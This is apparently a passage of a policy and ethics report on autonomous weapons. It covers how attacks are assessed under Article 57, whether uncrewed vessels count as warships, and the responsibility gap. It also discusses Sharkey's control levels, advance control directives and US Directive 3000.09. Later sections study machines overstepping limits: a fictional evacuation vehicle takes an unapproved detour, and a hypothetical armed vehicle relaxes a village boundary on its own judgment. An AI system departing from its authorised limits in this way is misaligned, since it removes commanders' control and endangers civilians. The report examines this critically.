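The broad reading treats a whole mission as one attack, which is closer to how commanders plan. Destroying one radar may achieve little by itself but much if other strikes open a path through the enemy's air defences. Ten states, including Britain, France, Germany and Australia, have declared that they assess military advantage from the attack as a whole, and the US military manual takes a similar position. A practical argument for the broad reading is that requiring a human decision for every shot would make it unlawful to leave a ship's defensive gun in automatic mode. The US Navy has had such a gun in service since 1980, and more than twenty other states have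 adopted it.

These declarations concern only how to measure military advantage, and do not excuse anyone from checking that each target is military. The ICRC accepts that a commander may count a destroyed radar as a step towards disabling an air-defence network. But it insists that an "attack as a whole" must be a finite event with defined limits, and that strikes with no such connection need separate assessments.

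The ICRC considers each engagement a separate attack, but holds that all of them begin when a person activates the weapon. It compares this to landmines, since several rules on attacks apply from the moment soldiers lay a mine. One human decision can therefore cover many attacks, but it has to be sound for every one of them. The user must consider every strike the weapon might make, wherever and whenever it operates, and account for foreseeable changes. Nobody can do this without tight limits on where the weapon goes, how long it stays active and what it can attack. The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons aimed at people and restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, in places without civilians.

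Sari objects that nobody can finish verifying a target that the weapon has not yet found. Before launching a Harpy, a radar-hunting drone, its operators can decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, but only after launch does the drone determine whether a particular signal comes from one, by comparing it with a stored library. Sari contrasts the Harpy with a more advanced weapon, modelled on the Israeli SPICE-250 guided bomb, that would recognise several kinds of vehicle by their appearance and choose among them. Its users would depend much more on the software, because a vehicle's appearance is a less direct sign of its status than a hostile radar's emissions.

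Sari is persuasive on verification but goes too far in arguing that the proportionality rule does not apply until the weapon has chosen its target. The rule concerns harm that "may be expected", so it calls for a forecast, and a commander can make a forecast that covers many possible targets. The commander can be confident before launch that no strike in an empty desert will cause excessive civilian harm, but in a busy town the possible outcomes vary too much for one forecast to cover them. In either case, Sari's suggestions are useful: the weapon could return the decision to a person, or break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. Sari also considers letting the machine weigh proportionality itself, but notes wide agreement that current AI cannot do this.

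In an invented example, a commander releases a drone at 06:00 to hunt self-propelled guns over farmland for two hours. It carries four missiles and needs no further approval to fire. Surveillance shows no civilians in the area. At 07:00 people from a nearby town start walking along a road that crosses the farmland. By 07:40 the drone has destroyed three guns in open fields. It then finds a fourth beside the road, where a strike would kill about twenty civilians.

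If the whole mission is one attack, the commander compares the total harm expected at 06:00 with the value of destroying up to four guns. No civilians were there then, so that one judgement may cover the fourth strike. Even if the commander had expected the twenty deaths, they might have seemed acceptable for four guns when they would not be for one. If the fourth strike is a separate attack that someone must judge when it happens, a person has to look at the road at 07:40 and will probably refuse.

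Under the ICRC's approach, the commander decides at 06:00 but must consider that possible fourth strike. If the town had announced an evacuation for 07:00, the commander should have ended the flight by then or kept the drone away from the road. If nobody could have foreseen the evacuation, the launch may have been lawful. But a commander who learns of it at 07:10 must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. That duty also applies on the broad reading. Under Sari's approach, someone or something has to assess proportionality when the drone finds the fourth gun, so the commander must arrange this before launch.

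A one-hour flight would have avoided the problem on any of these readings. The length of a mission determines how far ahead the commander has to predict where civilians will be.

### Who may fight at sea

The rules on attacks apply to every weapon, whatever carries it. At sea, the vessel's status also matters. Article 29 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces and carries external marks of its nationality. Its commander must be an officer commissioned by the government and named on an official service list. The ship must also be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

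These conditions grew out of the effort to end privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to plunder enemy trade. An international declaration abolished the practice in 1856, and a 1907 Hague convention set similar conditions for turning merchant ships into warships. The conditions ensured that a state was responsible for any ship that used force and that a named officer controlled the people aboard.

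According to the US Navy's legal handbook, introduced in the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, only warships may exercise belligerent rights at sea in wartime, which include attacking the enemy, enforcing a blockade, and stopping and searching merchant ships. In peacetime, warships have sovereign immunity, so another state may not seize them or subject them to its courts. An attack on a warship may entitle its state to use force in self-defence.

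Uncrewed craft have already caused a dispute over immunity. In December 2016 a Chinese warship seized a US Navy underwater drone in an incident involving the survey ship USNS Bowditch. The United States called the drone a "sovereign immune vessel" and got it back about five days later, as Schmitt and Goddard recount. The incident did not show that the drone was a warship, because other government ships on non-commercial service also have immunity. In *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, Schmitt and Goddard doubted that uncrewed craft could qualify as warships.

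Under the US handbook, by contrast, neither the commanding officer nor the crew has to be on board. The Newport Manual, a guide to the law of naval warfare by an international group of experts, takes the same position and is published by the US Naval War College. According to the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025), the second edition adds that even a vessel operating independently of human decision-making can have a commander and crew ashore or on another ship.

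*From technology to law*, a study of sea drones, argues that an officer can command from shore because the ordinary meaning of "command" does not require the officer to be in the same place as the ship. But it rules out a fully autonomous vessel with software in command, since software cannot hold a commission. It also interprets "manned by a crew" as requiring people on board. RSIS (2024), a Singapore research institute, likewise found that maritime drones fail the crew requirement.

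History supports the strict reading, because in 1907 nobody could crew a warship remotely. But Article 29 does not say where the crew must be, and it seems odd to let the captain work from shore but not the sailors. If the aim is to keep force at sea in the hands of disciplined state forces, sailors at consoles can meet it as long as they really control the vessel. Baird Maritime's *Unmanned vessels* also raises the possibility that remote command could fulfil the spirit of the law. An officer who is on the list but cannot direct the vessel would satisfy only the letter of it.

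There is still too little state practice to settle the question. *From technology to law* found no public evidence that Ukraine had classified its sea drones as warships, while Australia puts remote and autonomous craft in the broader category of "naval vessels". Putting a civilian mariner on board would not solve the problem, because the crew must be under military discipline. It could also create confusion about who is in command. Lawfare asks how far a remote commanding officer would be responsible for wrongful conduct if a civilian on board could override the vessel's orders.

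### Uncrewed craft as a ship's equipment

A navy could avoid these questions by treating an uncrewed craft as equipment of the ship that launches it. Warships already send out small boats to carry out raids, clear mines and board other vessels, and the Newport Manual recognises these uses even when a state has not formally designated the boats warships. By analogy, a frigate's captain would be responsible for its drone, as for its boats and torpedoes. Russia and Ukraine use expendable sea drones laden with explosives, which the manual also classes as weapons rather than warships.

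*From technology to law* would treat all fully uncrewed armed sea drones as weapons, by analogy with mines and torpedoes. A state could still attack with them, but the drones would have no belligerent rights of their own and no right of innocent passage, which lets ships cross another state's territorial waters peacefully. The study also proposes that an uncrewed craft disable itself within an hour of losing contact with its operator, a requirement similar to a 1907 rule for unanchored mines.

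When a craft stays near its parent ship and returns to it, treating the craft as equipment makes it easy to identify the responsible commander. This works less well for a large vessel that patrols alone for weeks, because the parent ship's captain may know little about what is happening around it. A drone launched from shore has no parent ship, so the force using it would have to name the officer in charge.

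### Military aircraft

Military aircraft share belligerent rights with warships, but no treaty defines them as precisely as Article 29 defines a warship. Rules drafted at The Hague in 1923, which states never adopted as a treaty, required a military commander and an entirely military crew. In 2009, experts convened by Harvard University updated the definition in a manual on air and missile warfare. Under the manual, a military aircraft is operated by the armed forces, carries military markings and is commanded by a member of the armed forces. A crew under military discipline must control it, man it or program it in advance.

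This wording clearly covers an aircraft with nobody on board, even one that flies a programmed route. The manual isn't binding, but armed forces have flown armed drones from ground stations for more than two decades, so remote crews are much less controversial in the air than at sea. But aircraft have no right of innocent passage, and a military drone needs permission to enter another state's airspace in peacetime. An aircraft's military status does not make its attacks lawful, since the people who plan or decide upon them must still comply with Article 57.

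### Britain's unfinished classification

Britain was still working out how to classify uncrewed surface vessels in 2026. Ben Obese-Jecty, a Conservative MP, asked what progress the Ministry of Defence had made since July on the rules for regulating and classifying them. The defence minister Luke Pollard replied that work was continuing with the Defence Maritime Regulator to "implement and inform" the current framework, Allison reported in the UK Defence Journal. Allison mentioned no new categories or completion date. Pollard added that the Royal Navy already operates its autonomous craft under Defence Maritime Regulations, the ministry's health, safety and environmental framework.

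Technical certification seems to be further along. In *The UK Naval Authority Glidepath to Certified IMO Degree 4 Autonomy*, Bain (2025), the authority's deputy head, wrote that standards for crewed vessels were "now modified for uncrewed". Degree 4 is the International Maritime Organization's highest level of autonomy, at which a ship's software makes its own decisions. But SMI, a British maritime industry body whose members would benefit from lighter rules, called the regulation of uncrewed defence systems "not fit for purpose" because its prescriptive rules were written for crewed vessels.

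A certificate that a vessel is safe to operate cannot make it a warship. To give its vessels that status, Britain would have to put each one under a commissioned officer, assign it a crew under naval discipline and take a position on whether the officer and crew can work from shore.

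## Whether each action needs its own decision

The ICRC accepts that one human decision can cover several strikes if its limits are tight enough. Philosophers and military writers have debated the related question of how much thought a person must give to an action, and how long beforehand, to be fairly held responsible for it. Some want a person to consider every target, while others would let a commander do most of the thinking before the platform leaves base.

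### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists when a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible, because the machine's behaviour came between a human decision and the result. People normally blame a machine's maker or operator because those people can predict and control what it does. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that nobody can predict a machine that learns, because its behaviour changes with experience, so neither its maker nor its operator is responsible for what it does. Society could give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

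The argument's weak step is its claim about prediction. A dog's owner cannot predict which passer-by the dog will bite, but may know enough to keep it on a lead. Similarly, a commander who cannot predict which vehicle a drone will misidentify may still know that the drone makes mistakes in towns. If engineers turn off the software's learning before deployment, testers can also measure how often it fails.

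In his 2007 paper "Killer Robots", the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths that weapons cause, and that an autonomous weapon leaves no suitable person. In his view, the programmers do not control what the weapon does after they hand it over. It would be unfair to blame the commander for choices the weapon made. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer.

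This argument applies only if the machine itself chooses. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interviewer asked Sparrow about a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Ukraine and that the New York Times had reported as fully autonomous. Sparrow was not convinced, because people had decided that the drone would attack propane tanks, picked the petrol station and fired the drone towards it. He compared this with anti-tank mines, some of which can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle, and said it was hard to worry much about those. An American anti-ship missile leaves more to software. Its users fire it towards a group of enemy ships, and it picks out the most valuable one.

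The size of any gap in responsibility therefore depends on what people decided before launch. Whoever chose the petrol station as the target should answer for the deaths there, even though software steered the drone for the last part of its flight.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four problems. The first is a gap in culpability, where nobody deserves blame. In the second, people cannot explain their actions to those affected, and in the third, officials cannot explain theirs to the public. In the fourth, the people who design and use a system do not see preventing harm as their job. Requiring deliberate action helps most with the last three. A commander who understood a weapon and set its limits can explain what happened, even if an unforeseeable fault means that nobody deserves blame.

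Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator nearest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame for a failure they could barely influence, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. The Australian officer who had ninety seconds to approve a strike is an obvious candidate, since that officer's name would have been on the approval if civilians had died.

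In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) argues that soldiers in this position are not responsible, because the system has left them without the awareness or ability to act. Devitt adds that operators who cannot keep up may avoid intervening for fear of blame, even when things seem to be going badly. Requiring a person to approve every action can therefore make matters worse if that person takes the blame but has no real control.

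### Sharkey's five levels

*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) sorts human supervision into five levels. Noel Sharkey chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
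| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

The ranking relies on a distinction in psychology between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Deliberate thinking takes attention and memory, and stress easily disrupts it. Automatic thinking settles on one explanation and ignores missing information. In Sharkey's example, an observer sees a man firing a rifle and takes him for an enemy, when a look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats.

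At level 3, the program proposes an answer, and people tend to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly, a tendency called automation bias that researchers have tested in experiments. Level 4 adds time pressure, and the attack goes ahead if the person does nothing. Sharkey argues that this default undermines legal presumptions that protect civilians. Even at level 2, a ranked list may lead a hurried operator to choose the top item.

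Sharkey lists five conditions for meaningful control. The commander or operator must be fully aware of the target area when starting the attack, be able to notice changes since it was planned, think actively about the attack, have enough time to deliberate, and be able to stop the attack quickly.

Sharkey's conditions are more useful than the levels. The levels mainly depend on who proposes the target, which is a poor guide to how carefully anyone considers it. An officer at level 3 who has live video and an hour to study one proposed target will probably deliberate much more than an officer at level 2 who must choose from a list of twenty in two minutes. The conditions are also very strict. For example, a ship's crew that fires a cruise missile at a distant airfield rarely has full awareness of the area at launch.

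Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) keep the five levels, slightly modified, but propose if-then rules instead of one standard for every weapon. The "if" part of each rule describes the mission, the place and how the weapon will perform its tasks. The "then" part gives the level of control the law would require. One rule might allow level 4 for a ship defending itself against missiles in open ocean, while another might require level 1 for an attack in a town. Someone still has to justify the level chosen for each use, but they can draw on facts about the mission, such as how many civilians are nearby and how much time there is.

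### Answering to the people affected

Elke Schwarz, a scholar at Queen Mary University of London, thinks this debate has become too technical. In *On the new demise of ethics*, Schwarz (2025) wrote that ethics had "taken a leave of absence" from armed forces that increasingly run on AI. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) traced the word "responsibility" to Latin terms for pledging something in return, so she understands it as an answer that one person owes another. In her view, someone who uses force must regard everyone it affects as a human being and not as a data point.

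Schwarz accepts that work on "responsible AI" is important, but objects that most of it is about whether a system complies with the law. An attack can be lawful and still be wrong. She wants armed forces to ask whether what they are doing now is likely to make the future more violent.

Her argument exposes a weakness in any requirement that relies on records. A force could trace every strike to a named officer who knew the system's error rate and stayed within its limits, even though that officer might never have thought about the people in the building. Advance authorisation makes this more likely, because the commander approves a class of targets and never sees the individuals in it.

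But this is also true of much older ways of fighting. A gunner who shells a map reference does not consider each soldier there, and few people think that shelling an enemy trench is wrong for that reason alone. If Schwarz's standard requires personal attention to everyone affected, most long-range weapons fail it, with or without AI. Her question about future violence is harder to answer. Each of 500 strikes might pass a careful review without anyone asking whether the force would have carried out so many if finding targets had not become so easy. Only senior commanders and governments can deal with that, by deciding how much force to use overall, since adding another approval to each strike would not settle it.

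### Whether institutions create the gap

Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), denies that AI creates a responsibility gap by itself. He attributes any gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". He argues that rifles and missiles never had intentions, and responsibility always lay with the people who used them. He compares an officer who trusts an algorithm without questioning it to one who orders artillery fire based on an unverified report. Matthias concluded from a machine's unpredictability that nobody is responsible for what it does, but Filler concludes that a commander who uses a system nobody can reliably understand in that setting is to blame for using it.

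He worries more about leaders who use AI to avoid feeling responsible. They can pass a decision through confidence scores and automated checks until it seems that the system authorised the killing, which he calls a "moral car wash". The work also splits into small tasks, such as collecting data, classifying objects and confirming a recommendation, so everyone involved can feel like a technician. Senior leaders may then say they knew too little about the system, which shifts blame to the operators and produces the problem Elish describes.

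Filler also warns against treating a reliable system as a sound judge. Suppose a commander uses software in the countryside that was trained in cities to flag certain behaviour as hostile, and that behaviour is normal in the countryside. The software works as designed, and Filler blames the person who relied on its certificate without considering the new setting. A commander who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable, he writes, "has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it".

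This is convincing for careless commanders, but it does not eliminate the gap for careful ones, such as the commander whose drone hit a minibus even though the mission stayed within every tested limit. Filler shows that someone can always be answerable, but not that someone is always at fault.

Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, attributes more of the problem to the technology, because people cannot inspect how deep learning systems reach their results, developers can game the evaluations, and responsibility is spread among designers, operators and policymakers. Yet the proposed remedies are mostly institutional, including named accountability roles, audits that use undisclosed tests, tiered deployment thresholds and a NATO evaluation standard. Chateigner compared these measures with eight documented cases from 1988 to 2025 and found that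 each addressed some kind of failure but none was enough alone. This comparison cannot show whether officials would have applied the remedies under pressure. But it does suggest that the two authors are closer than they seem, since opaque software makes good judgement harder but an institution still decides whether to field it.

Filler argues that refusing AI can also be wrong. He borrows the idea of "dirty hands" from political philosophy, which holds that leaders sometimes cannot avoid doing harm. If a well-constrained AI system would distinguish soldiers from civilians better than the existing human process, a commander who rejects it accepts avoidable deaths to keep a clear conscience. Yet Filler describes the AI option as "less proven", and elsewhere says that a simple, predictable system may be ethically preferable to an advanced but inscrutable one. Whether refusal is wrong therefore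 depends on how strong the commander's evidence is that the new system is better.

A hypothetical example shows how much evidence it takes to conclude that a commander who keeps using human crews is causing avoidable deaths. Suppose a brigade's crews mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one in 4 per cent of attacks, and a new system makes one such mistake in 50 trials, or 2 per cent. With so few trials, the system's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 11 per cent, so it might be worse than the crews. If the system made 20 mistakes in 1,000 realistic trials, the plausible range would narrow to about 1.2 to 3.1 per cent. Over 200 attacks, the commander could then expect about four mistakes with the system and eight with the crews, and would need a good reason to accept the extra four.

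A commander could use the system that recognizes targets more accurately and still have a person check its targets. Accurate recognition is a reason to use software, but it justifies removing human approval only if approval causes more harm than it prevents, for example by delaying action or wrongly overriding the system.

Filler argues that most human control happens before launch, through testing, operating limits and legal review, and dismisses stopping a weapon in flight as a fantasy. Planning does matter more when events move too fast for anyone to intervene. But many drones fly for an hour or more with a working communications link, and planning cannot replace the duty in Article 57 to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

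### Advance control directives

Devitt suggests an "advance control directive", in which a commander would decide beforehand what an autonomous system may do during a period when nobody can intervene. It is modelled on advance care directives, documents in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Those emerged in the 1970s to help people near the end of life avoid unwanted treatment, such as tube feeding.

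Devitt's proposal addresses three situations in which supervision works badly. A system for countering cyberattacks may act too fast for anyone to follow. An undersea surveillance craft may do nothing of interest for so long that its supervisor stops paying attention. A swarm may present too many decisions at once. Commanders would work through these situations in simulations that slow down fast events and speed up slow ones, with help from lawyers, engineers and operational experts.

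The finished directive would describe what the system can do, its weaknesses, and the terrain and weather it needs. It would list the legal obligations, the missions the commander has authorised and the risks the commander will accept. It would also divide responsibility between the manufacturer, the commander and any subordinates working alongside the system, and specify what records the system must keep. During the mission, the system would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive.

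A directive can produce deliberate action only if the commander understands it and is free to refuse it. Merely signing a document that the staff prepared would not be enough. Similarly, a patient's medical directive carries more weight if the patient understood the options and discussed them with experts several times. Devitt argues that a commander who received only partial information, chosen to suit someone else's agenda, cannot be morally responsible for the result.

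The comparison also reveals the main weakness, which Devitt acknowledges. There is a lot of evidence that medical directives do not improve the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly and real cases are more complicated than the plans. Devitt replies that engineers can restrict machines to a few functions, and that a machine will not change its mind or depart from what the commander authorised. This addresses disobedience, but patients' directives fail mostly because circumstances change. A drone could follow an outdated directive exactly and still kill civilians who arrived after the commander signed it.

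In a hospital, a relative or doctor at the bedside can also interpret the patient's wishes in light of what has happened since. Nobody is there to do this when a drone loses contact, so the commander has to decide beforehand what should end the permission. Devitt expects commanders to know a system's halting conditions, but the suggested contents of a directive have no separate entries for an expiry time or for events that cancel it, and both should be compulsory.

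A commander might allow a drone to attack radars in a stretch of desert for two hours. The permission would end early if the drone lost track of its position or detected vehicles it could not classify. If the drone then turned back, that would also be deliberate, because the commander had chosen that response. These conditions protect only against changes that the sensors can detect. For other changes, the commander still depends on the tight limits on time and place that the ICRC wants.

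### Commanding a machine by intent

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses Devitt's phrase for a looser arrangement. It starts from mission command, a practice that many Western armies trace to nineteenth-century Prussia. The commander states the operation's purpose, general method and required result (the "commander's intent"), and subordinates work out the details. They may depart from the plan if circumstances change, as long as they serve the intent. The paper would extend this practice to machines as members of a team. A machine could divide its task and delegate parts to other machines.

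They prefer this to meaningful human control, the standard that people should keep real control over the use of force, because they associate control with constant supervision. An enemy can jam the link that supervision needs, and waiting for a person gives up much of the speed that armies buy autonomous systems for. They also say that every deployment results from a chain of human decisions, so responsibility never disappears. As with Filler, this shows that someone made a decision, but not whether that person knew enough to answer for the result.

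In the main example, which is fictional, a soldier needs urgent surgery but nearby air defences make a helicopter too dangerous, so the commander sends the casualty out on an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses one that is partly under trees. The commander orders the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed and to report with a recommendation if any deviation adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time.

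Dust on the track slows the vehicle, which adds 2 to 3 per cent and stays within the limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the way. The detour would add 7 per cent, so the vehicle requests guidance, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when the news later arrives. Hepworth and colleagues present this as the kind of initiative a good human subordinate would show.

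The detour was sensible, since 7 per cent of a one-hour journey is about four minutes and the casualty could not wait. But it wasn't clearly a deliberate action, because the commander had not decided what the vehicle should do if it exceeded the limit and could not report. Approving the detour afterwards shows that the commander was content with the result, but it does not make the software's choice the commander's decision. One more sentence in the orders would have solved the problem: "If you cannot reach me, you may add up to 10 per cent."

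The same freedom would be dangerous in an armed vehicle. Suppose a commander orders one to destroy a rocket launcher but stay outside a village. The launcher drives into the village, the link fails, and the software relaxes the boundary because destroying the launcher was the mission's purpose. The commander can disapprove only after people have died. Commanders would therefore need to separate limits the software may relax to achieve the goal, such as time and fuel, from limits it may never relax, such as the permitted area and types of target.

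Hepworth and colleagues see part of the difficulty. They accept that a commander and a machine cannot have the mutual trust that mission command requires between people, and suggest that commanders can instead develop confidence in how the machine performs. A human lieutenant, though, shares the commander's training, can recognise an order that no longer makes sense, and has to answer for disobeying it. Hepworth and colleagues conclude that machines can work from a commander's intent, whereas an earlier assessment gave a mixed answer. Much of their support for this comes from the evacuation story, in which they decided how well the vehicle would understand its orders. They acknowledge that researchers still have no agreed way to measure a machine's understanding.

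Devitt expects orders for machines to be more detailed than orders for people, because people can interpret a brief instruction. Detailed orders are the safer approach for weapons. A statement of intent can help software choose a route or save fuel, but permission to attack should come from a specific list.

### How much time an attack leaves

Whether there is time to approve an action depends on the action, though lack of time is the usual practical argument against approving each one.

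A warship detects eight missiles at the same moment, 25 km away. They will arrive in about 83 seconds if they fly at 300 metres per second, or about 36 seconds if they fly at 700. An officer needs eight seconds to examine each missile on the screen and approve an interceptor, so approving all eight takes 64 seconds.

Against the slower missiles, the officer finishes with 19 seconds to spare. But if each interceptor takes ten seconds to reach its target, the margin falls to nine, and a single doubtful contact could use it up. Against the faster missiles, the last useful launch comes 26 seconds after detection. The officer can approve three interceptors by then, which leaves five missiles for the ship's last-moment defences.

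The navy could assign an officer to each missile, or let one officer approve all eight at once. Either method takes eight seconds and keeps a human in the loop. Neither allows much deliberation, because in eight seconds an officer can learn little about a distant object beyond what the software shows. A captain who sets the conditions for automatic fire that morning can check airline routes, find out where friendly aircraft will be and ask what the system has misidentified before, so in this case advance authorisation allows more careful thought than individual approval does.

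Missile defence also suits advance authorisation because the captain can define the target by how it moves, and an anti-ship missile has nobody on board. An airliner cruises at roughly 250 metres per second, so a minimum speed of 600 metres per second would exclude airliners, but it would also exclude slower missiles. To include those, the captain would have to combine a lower minimum with limits on height and direction. Alternatively, since slower missiles leave more time to respond, the captain could allow automatic fire only against the faster ones and require human approval for the rest. Someone should still be able to switch the system off if a friendly aircraft strays into the area.

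In a planned strike, the attacker chooses the moment. Suppose analysts spend six hours studying a building that they think contains ammunition, and an officer then reviews the case for 20 minutes. Cutting the review to 20 seconds would shorten the whole process by about 5 per cent, and the building will still be there after 20 minutes. But the people inside may have changed, and the review is the last chance to find out if, for example, a family has moved in.

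If commanders object that they have too many targets to review each one carefully, the force can assign more officers or attack fewer targets. Reviewing 100 targets a day for 30 minutes each takes 50 hours of work, or seven officers on eight-hour shifts. Extra officers would not help in missile defence, because they would not add to the 26 seconds available.

Speed can still matter over a whole campaign, because the side that finds and attacks targets faster may win. Filler describes a fear among planners that hesitation will become a weakness. But much of the delay in an attack comes from searching for targets, combining reports and moving weapons into range. Software can shorten all of these steps without reducing the time for human judgement.

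Some targets on land disappear quickly. If a rocket launcher will drive away in five minutes, an officer may still have time to look at live video and ask whether civilians are nearby. If there isn't enough time, the officer should weigh the risk that the launcher will fire again against the risk to civilians. If jamming prevents any contact, a commander might authorise an attack on launchers beforehand, limited to a short period and an area without civilians. That reasoning does not extend to people, because no measurement identifies a lawful human target the way speed identifies a missile, and a soldier who was a lawful target at launch may have surrendered by the time the weapon arrives.

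## What national rules and international texts require

Most governments agree that people remain responsible for what AI does in war. They disagree about whether someone must approve each attack, whether someone must be able to stop it, and which officer or official is accountable for it.

### The American standard of human judgment

The United States publishes unusually detailed rules. In November 2012, Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Pentagon replaced it with a new version in January 2023.

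The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". US officials defend leaving the term undefined, arguing that the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon, the mission and even the particular function. For example, *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), from the Lieber Institute, says a system that shoots down drones in a high-threat area may need less human input at the moment of firing than a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) over a city.

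The standard does not require anyone to approve each target, but other provisions limit what a weapon may do after launch. It must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or get operator input before continuing. Its controls must show operators what the system is doing and how to switch functions on and off. Weapons that use AI must also follow the department's ethical principles, one of which calls for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

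These provisions suit advance authorisation. If a commander releases a drone at 06:00 to hunt guns over farmland for two hours, the drone must stop at 08:00 or contact someone. But the directive does not settle whether two hours is too long. It only requires the people who authorise, direct or operate weapons to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, so the commander must work out the safe duration from the duties in Article 57.

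Pentagon officials have described the policy as stricter than it is. One told the Washington news outlet NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not use that phrase, and it allows for autonomous weapons with no human in the loop. The official also said that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command, which is closer to the directive's text.

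The directive divides that responsibility among many offices and does not make one named person answerable for each weapon. The heads of the armed services must certify that operators have been trained and make sure lawyers review each weapon. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in a region or field, must use weapons in ways that match their design, testing and approval. A commander who sent a drone into a town when testers had cleared it only for open country would therefore breach the directive, even if the drone hit only tanks.

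### Testing, senior reviews and exemptions

Before a weapon enters service, testers must try it in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures. They must look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software. If engineers later change the software, testers must check that they have not weakened any critical safety feature.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. An undersecretary oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and the directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while achieving the mission. The drone that misidentified two vehicles in 100 trials might pass or fail, depending on the threshold. A commander would need to see both the threshold and the test results to know what risk the department had accepted.

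In the United States, most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials both before formal development and before fielding. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the undersecretary for research in the first and the undersecretary for acquisition in the second. They check the design, testing, training, risks to people and objects that are not targets, and the legal review. A weapon needs new approval if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets take it outside the original approval.

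Whether a weapon needs this review depends on how the force intends to use it, as these illustrative cases show.

| Intended use | Senior review under the directive |
|---|---|
| A missile homes in on a tank that an operator selected | No, because the weapon is semi-autonomous |
| Drones search an area and attack any armoured vehicle they find | Yes, before development and before fielding |
| A crewed ship's gun fires automatically at incoming missiles while an operator supervises | No, under an exemption for local defence |
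| A drone boat's supervised gun shoots down drones attacking the boat | No, under an exemption for defending uncrewed craft |
| A radio-frequency device stalls vehicle engines without an operator choosing each one | No, under an exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel |
| Software recommends targets to an officer and controls no weapon | No, because the directive covers only weapon systems |

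The first two cases differ because of how a "specific target group" is defined. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. An operator who authorises attacks on every tank of a certain model has chosen a class and left the software to select the individual targets. The Pentagon therefore treats this broader advance authorisation as riskier and requires its most senior officials to approve the weapon first.

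The local-defence exemption from the special review applies to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, and to urgent or overwhelming attacks. It doesn't expressly exclude aircraft or boats with people aboard, so a gun exempt from the review could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile and kill the crew.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need. Any of the senior officials who conduct the reviews may ask for a waiver. A waiver lifts the requirement for senior approval, including the list of things the reviewers must check. The general duties to test the weapon, examine its legality and allow for human judgment still apply because they appear elsewhere in the directive, but officials outside the programme no longer have to confirm that the programme has met them.

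The directive also excludes cyber weapons, mines and unarmed platforms. The most important exclusion now may be software that is not part of a weapon. For example, the directive would not govern a program that proposed hundreds of buildings a day as targets if crews attacked them with ordinary bombs. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole process of finding and attacking a target as a weapon system. That would bring such software under review, but officials would have to decide where the system begins, because nearly every military database contributes something to an attack.

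### The order to rewrite the directive

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new Pentagon policy under which AI suppliers must let the department put their models to "any lawful use". The order also implied that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints. The department's directive demands more than the law does, since no treaty requires three senior officials to approve a weapon twice. If suppliers cannot add limits of their own, the department's policy becomes the main restraint beyond the law, and the department can rewrite that policy.

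President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to complete it and requires the secretary to review the directive every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle.

The update was still pending in July, when Just Security examined the Pentagon's definitions. The deadline fell on 3 September, but no revised text had appeared publicly by early December, so the January 2023 version of the rules is still the latest public one.

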